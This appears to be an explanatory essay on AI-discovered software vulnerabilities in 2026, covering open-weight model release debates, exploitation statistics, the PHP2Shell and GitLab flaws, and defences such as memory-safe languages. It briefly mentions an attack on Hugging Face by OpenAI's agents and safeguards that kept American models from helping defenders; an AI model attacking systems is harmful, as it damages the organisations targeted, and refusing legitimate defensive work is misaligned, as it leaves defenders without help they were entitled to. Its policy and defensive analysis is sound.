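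A narrow agreement might be easier to reach than a general slowdown. Developers could promise to wait a minimum period, perhaps three months, between giving defenders a model and publishing its weights. Everyone would notice if a developer published early, so inspectors wouldn't need access to anyone's training. But the release couldn't be undone, and the agreement would work only if Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and any newcomer all kept to it.

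### The case for releasing early

Some security experts think this effort is a mistake. Uren calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a Mythos-class model on their desk. Schneier (2026) argues in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* that regulation would have to be global, which seems impossible at present. He wants the US government to make clear that it won't ban models that are good at hacking, because restrictions on American models could push defenders towards Chinese ones.

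Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after the attack by OpenAI's agents because safeguards had kept American models from helping, Axios reported. Z.ai argues that defenders need an "open shield" and offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. It claims that its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high severity.

The unilateralist's curse is a reason for restraint only if release does more harm than good, so it doesn't settle the question. If release is beneficial, having many independent developers helps, because one of them will probably go ahead when the others are too timid. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their advice to conform.

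For cybersecurity, the answer depends on how many flaws defenders can fix in the extra time. Amodei disputes the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and wants the question settled by testing. His main example is biology, where making a vaccine or drug can take years, while an attacker may need much less time. Software fixes are faster to make and distribute, so the case for early release is stronger in cybersecurity. It is weakest when defenders know of many serious flaws but have finished few fixes, as was true of open-source maintainers in August.

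Uren's argument is also stronger against permanent restriction than against a delay. When he called the Mythos debate moot in June, the best open-weight models were still far behind at writing exploits. OpenAI also wrote in its April action plan that these capabilities would almost certainly spread worldwide, but it still wanted to use the temporary lead.

Even if somebody else would soon publish anyway, a developer that publishes first is still responsible for the harm done before that next release, and is excused only for harm that would have happened after it.

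## What happened once attackers could use comparable models?

Attackers exploited more flaws in 2026 than in 2025, and in October operators took government websites offline in several countries because of flaws in a common programming language. But by early December, more than three months after GLM-5.3's weights appeared, the disaster some people feared hadn't happened. It is unclear how much open-weight models contributed to the increase in attacks, which began before anyone could download GLM-5.3.

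These months are a kind of natural experiment, in which a condition changes without a researcher's intervention and people can compare what came before and after. The comparison is imperfect because GLM-5.3 may have been weaker than Mythos Preview, attackers already had other AI tools, and defenders kept changing their software throughout.

### What people predicted in April

Lambert, who writes about open models, later collected several of the warnings that followed the announcement of Mythos Preview, including the first three below.

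- On April 7, Anthropic wrote that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe" if such capabilities spread to careless or hostile users.
- On April 9, Mowshowitz wrote that the model would give attackers zero-days for "essentially all the software on Earth", and that "It would be chaos."
- On April 10, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of it.
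- On April 16, deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, predicted for Google that code would eventually be harder to exploit than ever, but that the transition would be a "critical window of risk".

None of these forecasts gave a number or a date, so they are hard to score. The best-known optimistic forecast from April was probably from Mozilla's Bobby Holley, who said defenders could "finally find them all". Lambert made a more direct claim, that an open-weight Mythos would have been tolerable, but he made it in about early October, when a month of evidence was already available, so it is less of a prediction than the others.

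### More attacks, mostly on published flaws

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) has the broadest data. It covers January to August, ending within days of the release of GLM-5.3's weights, so it is mainly a baseline for the experiment.

Even that baseline was rising quickly. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, reports that the number of newly published flaws rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. Subtracting zero-days from the monthly averages shows where most of the growth was:

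| Flaws that attackers exploited, per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| Flaws that were already public | 2½ | 7 |
| Total | 10½ | 18 |

Attacks on published flaws nearly tripled, while zero-day attacks rose much less, as one would expect if attackers find it easier to use AI on published fixes.

August was an exception, with 22 zero-days. Without it, the 2026 average would be a little over nine a month, hardly more than in 2025. Downloaded copies of GLM-5.3 can't explain the jump, because they existed for only the last few days of the month.

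The kinds of flaws changed too. Half of the flaws that Google thinks AI discovered let an attacker run code on the target remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google rated 58% of the AI discoveries medium risk and 39% low risk, compared with 28% and 69% of the others. That leaves about 3% of each group for higher ratings. Google thinks much of the difference in risk reflects researchers' choice to point AI agents at critical infrastructure.

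Google reports one good example of attackers using a flaw that AI discovered. An autonomous agent from Hacktron AI found a way into BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more groups were doing so by the seventh day. But this was around February, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Google calls such cases an early indicator, not an established trend.

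Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports newer figures from Talos, Cisco's security research group, for the period after GLM-5.3's release. Published flaws were up 105% from a year earlier, while additions to CISA's list of exploited flaws were up 37%. The share of published flaws that ended up on the list fell by about a third, although attackers were still exploiting more flaws in total.

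Microsoft's monthly updates show a similar pattern. Before June, Microsoft published about 100 vulnerability notices a month. It published 975 in September and 1,415 in October, but Talos counted only three September flaws and one October flaw that attackers had exploited. That is mildly reassuring about zero-days in Microsoft's products, but Talos's October count dates from the day of the update, so it leaves out any attacks that began afterwards.

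CISA's list also misses attacks. In November, VulnCheck and others published more than 100 flaws in OpenEMR, free medical-records software that an estimated 100,000 healthcare providers use. VulnCheck set up decoy copies in seven countries, and attacks began within a day of its first batch of disclosures. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports 1,053 attacks between November 9 and 27, all from 12 internet addresses. The attackers stole database passwords from the decoys and installed hidden ways back in. By December 4, CISA's list still had none of the eight flaws the attackers had used.

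VulnCheck's list competes with CISA's, and attacks on decoys don't show how many clinics lost data. Still, the case is worrying because a small clinic is unlikely to install an update within a day.

*Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports a broader count of public exploits and vulnerability write-ups. VulnCheck's researchers had reviewed more than 17,800 by mid-August 2026, equal to 87% of the total for 2025. At that pace, the 2026 total would be nearly 40% higher than the 2025 total. The rise in usable exploits may be smaller, since AI-generated fakes are now common and many projects that VulnCheck rejects contain no exploit code.

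Attackers are also quick. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of vulnerability exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 started within a week of disclosure, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*. But one quarter's figure doesn't show whether attackers have become faster, and some were already very fast before GLM-5.3. On August 20, about a week before the model's weights appeared, Arghire (2026), in *Critical GitLab Flaw Exploited Shortly After Disclosure*, reported attacks on a newly disclosed flaw in GitLab, which companies use to store and build their software. Attackers exploited another GitLab flaw a day after its disclosure in September, according to Arghire (2026), in *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure*.

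### The PHP flaws

The most disruptive case came on October 21, when PHP's maintainers fixed two flaws that researchers had nicknamed PHP2Shell. An estimated 70% of websites use PHP. After certain failures, such as running out of memory, PHP could keep using corrupted memory, and an attacker might then take control of the server with a later request, without a password. Researchers at the security company Wiz ranked the flaws among the most severe "arguably in software history" (Sabin, 2026, *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*).

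A PHP developer had noticed signs of one of the flaws during a security audit in 2024, according to *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026). Work on a fix kept stalling because nobody had shown that an attacker could use the flaw to take over a server, and the proposed fixes would have slowed PHP down or broken other software.

AI helped supply the missing proof. On July 30, 2026, Ryan Austin of the security firm Calif began examining PHP for Patch the Planet, OpenAI's project with Trail of Bits. Calif reported a working attack on August 11, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* says that Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol and that Wiz independently found both flaws. Austin also credits his own knowledge of old PHP bugs and warns that a generic prompt won't make a model find everything.

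At least up to August 11, this is what early access is supposed to achieve. Defenders had a working attack about 17 days before anyone could download GLM-5.3. But the fix took another 71 days, and for nearly eight weeks of that, attackers had a model that may have been comparable to Mythos Preview.

On October 17, before the fix came out, one of Amazon's decoy servers recorded an apparent attempt to exploit the flaws. Amazon doesn't know how the attacker learned of them or whether the attempt would have worked on a real server. The attacker could have found the flaws with AI, heard about them from someone involved in the repair, or known about them for years. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* that several security companies saw attempts before the patches were released.

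The secrecy then broke down. On October 20, the flaws' identification numbers began circulating, and PHP's maintainers brought the release forward a day, to October 21. Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack. Chainguard released software containing the fixes more than six hours early, so anyone who noticed could compare the old and new versions.

Many operators shut their sites down until they could install the fix:

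- The Dutch government took down several sites, including DigiD, which people use to log in to public services, as EconoTimes' *PHP Flaws Put Dutch Government and European Patent Office Sites Offline* (2026) reports. The European Patent Office disabled its website and several online portals.
- The Dutch parliament, data protection agency and national cyber security centre also went offline, according to Gore-Langton (2026), in *Government websites taken offline over hacking vulnerabilities*.
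- Finland suspended its online government services, and Oxford's city council took down its website, according to Xinhua's *Critical PHP flaws prompt shutdowns of government websites across Europe* (2026).
- Wikipedia and the forum 4chan took some services offline.

These shutdowns were precautions and don't show that anyone had broken in, but attacks did follow. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported mass activity soon after the fixes came out and noted that many servers run outdated versions of PHP. A week later, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) described attacks by China-linked hackers on targets in four countries. The hackers had taken control of 24 firewalls and broken into a network linked to the US government.

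That is serious, but small compared with what a flaw in 70% of websites might have allowed. The shutdowns and Cloudflare's advance preparations may have prevented some attacks. Wiz also found that exploiting the flaws took "an exceptionally complex chain of steps", which probably stopped many criminals from using them at first.

### GitLab and Binance

GitLab had two flaws with the maximum severity score of 10 in October. Its October 12 release fixed the first and 23 less severe flaws, according to *GitLab Fixes CVSS 10 Flaw in CI/CD Regex Engine* (Smith, 2026). GitLab had already updated its hosted service, but customers who ran their own copies had to install the fix themselves.

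Ten days later they had to patch again. eSecurity Planet's *GitLab Patches Second 10.0 RCE Flaw in October, Forcing Another Security Update* (2026) warned that the earlier fixes weren't enough. The second flaw could let someone without an account run code on a customer's server, and it affected 12 years of releases, according to The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026). Customers who had promptly installed the first update were still exposed to it.

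Flaws in the programming tool Node.js and the media software Plex emerged the same week, as did breaches involving two developer services, LiteLLM and Railway. EconoTimes' *AI Speeds Software Bug Discovery, Narrowing Defenders' Patch Window* (2026) quotes Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, as expecting "busy months ahead" because he knew of more serious flaws in critical software.

In late October, hackers also stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism's account of Binance's investigation, the thieves spent months preparing, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool. Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post that the tool was Binance's own and that nothing else about the theft was new or required AI. If he is right, the theft didn't depend on the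 attackers having their own AI. Lambert also considers cryptocurrency a poor guide to new harms, because hackers were robbing the industry long before these models existed.

### Would an open Mythos in April have been tolerable?

In early October, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April. GLM-5.3 had reached the level of ability people had feared and had been downloadable for over a month, yet there was little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert concluded that an open Mythos would have caused more incidents, but by accelerating existing trends rather than causing "a step change in risk".

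This argument depends on GLM-5.3 matching Mythos Preview, which testers dispute. It also assumes attackers would have faced much the same conditions in April as in September. But by September, defenders had been using Mythos Preview for about five months. Mozilla had fixed hundreds of flaws, and large companies had searched much of their own code. If early access worked, it would have made a later open release less harmful, so a fairly calm September doesn't show that the head start was unnecessary.

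Lambert could reply that defenders hadn't fixed very much. Even in November, Anthropic knew of fixes for only 12% of the flaws it had reported to open-source projects. Attackers in September therefore had many of the same open-source flaws to exploit as they would have had in April, and there was still no disaster. This reply works well for open-source software, though maintainers may have fixed the most dangerous flaws first. It is weaker for browsers and for companies that fixed their own code quickly.

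A month was also a short time to judge by. Attackers need time to learn how to use a new model and build tools around it, and some victims may not yet have known that anyone had broken in.

On October 30, after the PHP and GitLab flaws, Lambert said he largely stood by his argument but was "nervous about it". He no longer thought "fine" was quite the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. He also gave more credit to people who had warned of a period of instability without calling it a catastrophe.

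Lambert still thought the chaos had been limited to companies that run large digital products. The October shutdowns are evidence against this, since people in the Netherlands and Finland lost access to public services. But their governments chose to shut those services down, which is much less alarming than if attackers had done it.

Anthropic read the same period differently. In their September report, Fasano and colleagues treated GLM-5.3's release as the arrival of the danger Anthropic had predicted. Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox supported their view of the model's abilities, but not of how criminals were using it. Dane Knecht, Cloudflare's technology chief, said AI would keep finding flaws like PHP's and called for a "new shared playbook" for responding to them. Anthropic and Cloudflare both sell protection against such attacks. Lambert, who has supported open models for years, also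 has a stake in the argument.

### Why the cause is hard to identify

A rise in published flaws usually means that defenders are finding more of them. But publication also helps attackers, so the defenders' own search may have caused some of the growth in attacks on published flaws. If so, that part of the growth could have happened without any new open-weight model.

Investigators rarely know whether an attacker used a model, or which one. Baines could say only that the OpenEMR attackers had "purpose-built (or AI-built) tools". In May, long before GLM-5.3, Google reported finding an attacker with a zero-day exploit that AI had probably helped develop (Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*). The best direct sign of attackers running their own models is the automated tool that Google found in November (Laurente-Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds AI Tool Turning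 Security Patches Into Exploits*), though it ran only some of its models locally.

Evidence of attacks often arrives late, especially when spies want to stay hidden. In its review of zero-days in 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group warned that its totals could change as investigators discovered past incidents. The counts for September to November 2026 will probably rise for the same reason.

The numbers are also small enough for chance to hide a real effect. Suppose attackers normally use 11 zero-days a month and GLM-5.3 raised this to 14. Even if attacks were independent, the monthly count would typically vary by about three, as much as the rise. It would take about five months of data, or until late January 2027, to be fairly confident that the rise was real. Attacks tend to come in bursts, as they did in August, so the wait would probably be longer.

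Even with more data, researchers couldn't know what would have happened without early access. They could estimate the effect of early access by comparing programs that defenders had searched thoroughly with similar programs they hadn't. If early access helped, attackers should have found fewer zero-days in the thoroughly searched programs after August. The estimate would be rough because defenders searched the most important programs first, and attackers prefer those too.

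### How the April predictions have held up

The record counts against the strongest warnings, which predicted widespread, visible breakdowns within weeks of a comparable open model's release. By early December, GLM-5.3 had been available for about 14 weeks without causing such breakdowns. The evidence is weaker for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which more clearly matches Mythos, because Moonshot published its weights only in early November. The record also doesn't show what would have happened if a comparable model had been released in April, before defenders had fixed anything with Mythos Preview's help.

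Milder predictions have held up better. Anthropic wrote only that the fallout "could" be severe, so a few months without a disaster can't disprove its claim. Mowshowitz's "chaos" fairly describes October for the people who had to update websites and servers, but exaggerates what most users experienced. Google's "critical window of risk" fits the evidence best, though it is also the vaguest prediction and so the easiest to get right.

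Lambert's expectation of an acceleration has also held up fairly well so far. Attackers exploited more flaws, and some began within a day of disclosure, but both were already happening before GLM-5.3. The public record would look the same if an attacker had used the model to break into a power company in September and was still waiting to act.

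## Can a short head start give lasting protection?

Defenders can use a short head start to fix particular flaws for good, but that alone probably can't keep a large program safe for long. New models and tools keep finding flaws that earlier searches missed, and programmers keep adding more. Changes that rule out a whole class of flaws give longer protection, but many take years to make.

### Does fixing flaws one by one ever finish?

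The best-known case for doubt came in 2005 from Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* Someone who discovers a flaw can report it or keep quiet. A report leads to a published fix, which attackers then use against everyone who hasn't installed it. If the finder keeps quiet, no harm follows unless an attacker finds the flaw too. In that case the attacker uses it secretly for a while, and the public phase follows once somebody notices. If p is the chance that an attacker finds the flaw, reporting it reduces the expected harm only when:

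p × (cost of secret attacks + cost of public attacks) > cost of public attacks

Suppose the secret phase would cost $2 million and the public phase $10 million (invented figures). Reporting is then worthwhile only if p is above 83%.

Rescorla argued that p can be high only if a program has so few flaws that finding them noticeably reduces the number left. Reports of flaws in any given version should then become rarer over time. To check, he took 1,391 flaws from a US government database and grouped them by the year they entered the software. Of the four groups from 1997 to 2000, only 1999 showed a clear decline. On the most favourable analysis, it took about two and a half years to find half the flaws, and Rescorla couldn't rule out that there was no decline.

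The database was a weak basis for this, because people who reported a flaw often checked only recent versions, which made old flaws look new. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter avoided the problem by tracing each flaw through the complete code history of the OpenBSD operating system. They covered 15 versions over seven and a half years and found 140 flaws, 87 of which were already in the first version. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, they estimated that people had found about two thirds of the old flaws, which would leave roughly 40.

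This is good evidence that fixing can reduce the supply of flaws, at least in a system whose developers care unusually strongly about security. Ozment and Schechter couldn't measure how hard people were searching, so some of the decline could be due to people searching less. The decline was also slow. People took at least 2.6 years to find half of the old flaws they eventually reported, which is several times longer than any head start in 2026. Mythos Preview still found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD.

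AI changes both sides of Rescorla's formula. Different models find some of the same flaws, which raises p, the chance that a flaw will be rediscovered. Attackers also exploit flaws faster once fixes are published, which makes the public phase more harmful. Reporting flaws therefore helps most where people install updates quickly.

### What repeated scans find

Two equally thorough scans can be used to estimate how many flaws a piece of software contains. If the first finds *a* flaws and the second finds *b* new ones, the total is about *a*² / (*a* − *b*). HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* gives a hypothetical case in which the scans find 800 and then 720, for a total of 8,000, which means each scan found only a tenth of the flaws present. If the second scan had found 80, the total would have been about 890, and the search would be nearly finished.

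*The History Is the Detector* (2026) shows how such estimates can mislead. Its scanner used rules drawn from past flaws to pick out 8,115 suspicious places in Pillow, an image library for the Python language, and then had a small OpenAI model judge each one. Ten identical scans reported about 134 places each, but only 56 places appeared in every scan. On average, a second scan added 32 new places and a third added 18. The simple formula would put the total at about 176, yet the ten scans together reported 243, because some places were much harder to recognize than others. (Nobody confirmed that these were all real flaws.)

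Stronger models added little. GPT-5.5 cost about $900 per scan, compared with $161 for the small model, but no model tested reported more than four places that the ten cheap scans had missed. On this evidence alone, the search looks nearly complete.

The version of Pillow in the test contained 21 vulnerabilities that people later disclosed and fixed. The scanner's rules excluded 16 of them before the model was run, so more scans of the same kind would never have found those. The ten scans found four of the other five.

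The same paper compared five scanning set-ups on an old version of the cryptography library wolfSSL, which contained 64 flaws that its developers later disclosed. The best set-up found 33 and all five together found 43, leaving 21 undetected. So when a scan stops finding flaws, the program may still have many that the scan's method can't find.

curl is the best real test, because so many people have searched it with AI:

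| Search of curl | Reported | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Several AI tools, over 8 to 10 months to May 2026 | 200 to 300 bugs fixed | Probably a dozen or more |
| Mythos Preview, May | 5 | 1 |
| A Trail of Bits engineer, June | 22 | 1 at first count |
| Aisle's system, after Mythos | Not known | 6 |
| Anthropic's open-source scanner, November | 45 | 5 |

The first two rows come from *mythos finds a=* (Stenberg, 2026), which says that new bugs were slowly becoming harder to find. The June figures are from Stenberg's weekly email. The six flaws are a claim by Fort, the founder of Aisle, who says they include the oldest issue ever found in curl. The searches differed in effort, so the counts don't show a trend. But if Mythos had found nearly all of curl's flaws, later searches should have found almost nothing. In October the project also fixed a high-severity flaw, a rating it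 had given only two others since 2021.

Flaws are still turning up in Firefox too. Mozilla fixed more high-impact flaws in August, including at least two reported by an OpenAI researcher, and GLM-5.3 found a new flaw in the autumn. Some of these flaws may be in code that Mozilla wrote after its big search in April.

The number of published flaws is a poor guide to how many remain. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) found in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* that the rate of discovery depends much more on outside factors than on the quality of the software. A surge in searching would likely produce a surge in published flaws in 2026 whether many or few remain.

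The age of the flaws is more informative. Stenberg argues in *Approaching zero bugs?* (2026) that once tools have found nearly all the old flaws, new reports should mostly concern recent code. In April the ages of curl's vulnerabilities hadn't started to fall. Lbath, Suri and colleagues looked at a wider set of software in *SoK* (2026) and found no sign by October that old flaws were running out. Where they could date the code, people were reporting serious flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025, and old flaws made up a larger share of the total than before. They could date most flaws in the Linux kernel but only 2 to 3% of those elsewhere, so the pattern could be different in much of the world's software.

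### A series of head starts

If each stronger model finds flaws that its predecessor missed, defenders get a series of head starts. Whether these give lasting protection depends on how many new flaws programmers add in the meantime.

Suppose a program starts with 1,000 flaws, and a stronger model arrives every six months. Defenders use each head start to find and fix 40% of the flaws in the program at that point. Then programmers add new code. All the numbers here are invented:

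| Model | No new flaws: fixed / left | 50 new flaws each time: fixed / left | 500 new flaws each time: fixed / left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 400 / 600 | 400 / 650 | 400 / 1,100 |
| Second | 240 / 360 | 260 / 440 | 440 / 1,160 |
| Third | 144 / 216 | 176 / 314 | 464 / 1,196 |
| Fourth | 86 / 130 | 126 / 238 | 478 / 1,218 |

In the first two cases, each model finds fewer flaws than the last, and the program gets safer. In the third, defenders fix more flaws each round, but the total still grows. The total eventually settles at the number of new flaws per round divided by the share that defenders fix, which is 125 in the second case and 1,250 in the third. If programmers added more new flaws each round than the last, it would never settle.

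Slow repair is as damaging as careless programming. If defenders fixed only 12% of the flaws each round, the known patch rate for Anthropic's open-source reports in November, even 50 new flaws per round would leave the program with about 417 flaws.

For the series to protect people, defenders must also get the next model before attackers match the last one. That happened in 2026 for Glasswing members, who got Mythos 5 before GLM-5.3's weights came out. Even then, attackers who match the old model can exploit any flaws it found that nobody has fixed.

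### Removing whole classes of flaws

In a 2004 mailing-list reply to Rescorla, Ariel Waissbein of Core Security argued that the real benefit of finding flaws comes later, when people learn from their mistakes and find "conclusive solutions". Firefox's locked objects, which Mythos Preview repeatedly failed to tamper with, are a good example of such a solution. The Mythos scan of curl also found no memory errors, which its report attributed to protective code such as buffers with a fixed maximum size.

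Memory-safe languages apply this idea to entire programs. C and C++ let a program read or write memory outside the space it was given, and attackers exploit such mistakes to take control. Rust and similar languages reject most of this code before it runs, or stop the program when it tries to access memory outside that space. Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for 15 defences and rated it strong only for memory-safe languages. Memory errors fell from 76% of the vulnerabilities in Google's Android system in 2019 to below 20% in 2025.

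That took six years, and the strong evidence concerns new code. Old code stays in use for a long time. In Ozment and Schechter's study, at least 61% of OpenBSD's lines were unchanged after seven and a half years. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says that the company, an early leader in Rust, still can't stop everything to rewrite decades of C++.

AI translation might change this. According to Lbath and colleagues, the largest C programs that models have translated into safe Rust have a few thousand lines, while curl has 176,000 and is far smaller than a browser. That limit could rise quickly as models improve. Even then, developers would have to check that the new program does everything users relied on in the old one, including undocumented behaviour. For a large program, this checking is likely to take much longer than a few months.

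A machine-checked proof goes further than a scan. Someone states precisely what the code must do, and a computer verifies a mathematical argument that the code does it for every permitted input. One company reported using AI to prove that 239 entry points in 123 software libraries can't crash, though only for inputs of limited size. Lbath and colleagues call this evidence weak. A program that doesn't crash can still show one customer's records to another, and a proof rules that out only if someone included it in the requirements. Most failures of verified systems have occurred where they connect to unverified code. A few months might be enough for narrow proofs about small, critical libraries, but nobody has shown that the method works for a whole browser or operating system.

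Isolation limits what an attacker gains from the flaws that remain in software. Chrome's Site Isolation, for instance, runs different websites in separate processes so that a malicious page can't easily read data from a bank's page. The design covers 94 flaws of this type that people reported between 2014 and 2018, and new reports fell from nine to two in six months. Isolation uses extra memory and takes a lot of engineering, since someone has to decide what each component may access. Lbath and colleagues found no tests of AI agents doing this for more than a single component. Isolation only raises the number of flaws an attacker needs. GLM-5.3, for example, combined two to get a file out of Firefox.

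The quickest option is to delete code. Researchers have removed 50 to 85% of the code that attackers could reach in an operating system's kernel by leaving out features a particular machine didn't need. One company used AI to cut a fifth of the code that a stranger can reach before logging in to OpenSSH, a remote-login program. Stenberg (2026) lists several features that curl will drop, including support for two old Microsoft protocols, NTLM and SMB. A maintainer can remove a feature within a single head start if few users still depend on it. Retiring a hospital scanner or a pump controller takes longer, because someone has to buy and install a replacement.

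Some changes that address a whole class of flaws could spread almost as fast as an ordinary update. In cross-site scripting, one of the most common attacks on websites, an attacker inserts code into a page, for example through a comment box. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) describes work on making the browser remove such code, with no changes to the website's own software. If it works, one browser release could protect many sites whose owners never scan for flaws. The feature was still in development in July.

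No one has properly tested these defences against AI attackers, so the grades are based on how well they worked against people and older tools.

### Who wins in the long run?

Anthropic expects defenders to win because developers will catch flaws before releasing their code. This is the strongest argument for optimism. Attackers can't search a program that only its developer has seen, so the developer gets a small head start with every release, whatever models are on the market. Each change is also short, so it is cheap to check repeatedly. In the invented example, catching 80% of the 500 new flaws before release would cut the number eventually left from 1,250 to 250.

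Open-source developers often work in public, so they need to check changes before they enter the shared code. curl already has AI tools review proposed changes. Stenberg says the code would be worse without these tools, but that the project still adds bugs.

Mozilla makes a related argument that attackers used to benefit from flaws that experts could find but machines couldn't, because they could spend months of expert work on a single flaw. If machines can find whatever experts can, attackers lose that advantage. Public records give this some support. In 2026, the number of flaws that software makers published in their own products rose 2.8 times, while the number published by outside organizations rose 1.6 times. Lbath and colleagues think this suggests that software makers have gained the most so far.

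But a model that checks code before release may miss flaws that next year's model can find. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. They found that both programs had become more secure, but developers weren't necessarily writing safer code than before, even with better tools. Mozilla worries that AI-written software could become too complicated for people to understand, in which case new flaws might appear as fast as anyone could find them. Scanning code also can't stop an employee from giving an attacker a password.

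Schneier on Security agrees that the technology favours defenders, provided they can write patches and get them to users quickly. Browsers and cloud services come close to meeting that condition, and defenders will probably win there. Much of the older software that power companies and hospitals run does not meet it. Lbath and colleagues cite Verizon's finding that organizations had fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities known to be under attack in 2025.

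Stenberg describes a meeting with a large American power company whose scanner had found an outdated copy of curl's code in a Windows system folder. The company asked him to update it, but he couldn't. Some other application had probably installed the file, and only whoever built that copy could safely replace it. He advised the company to start by finding out which application had installed it.
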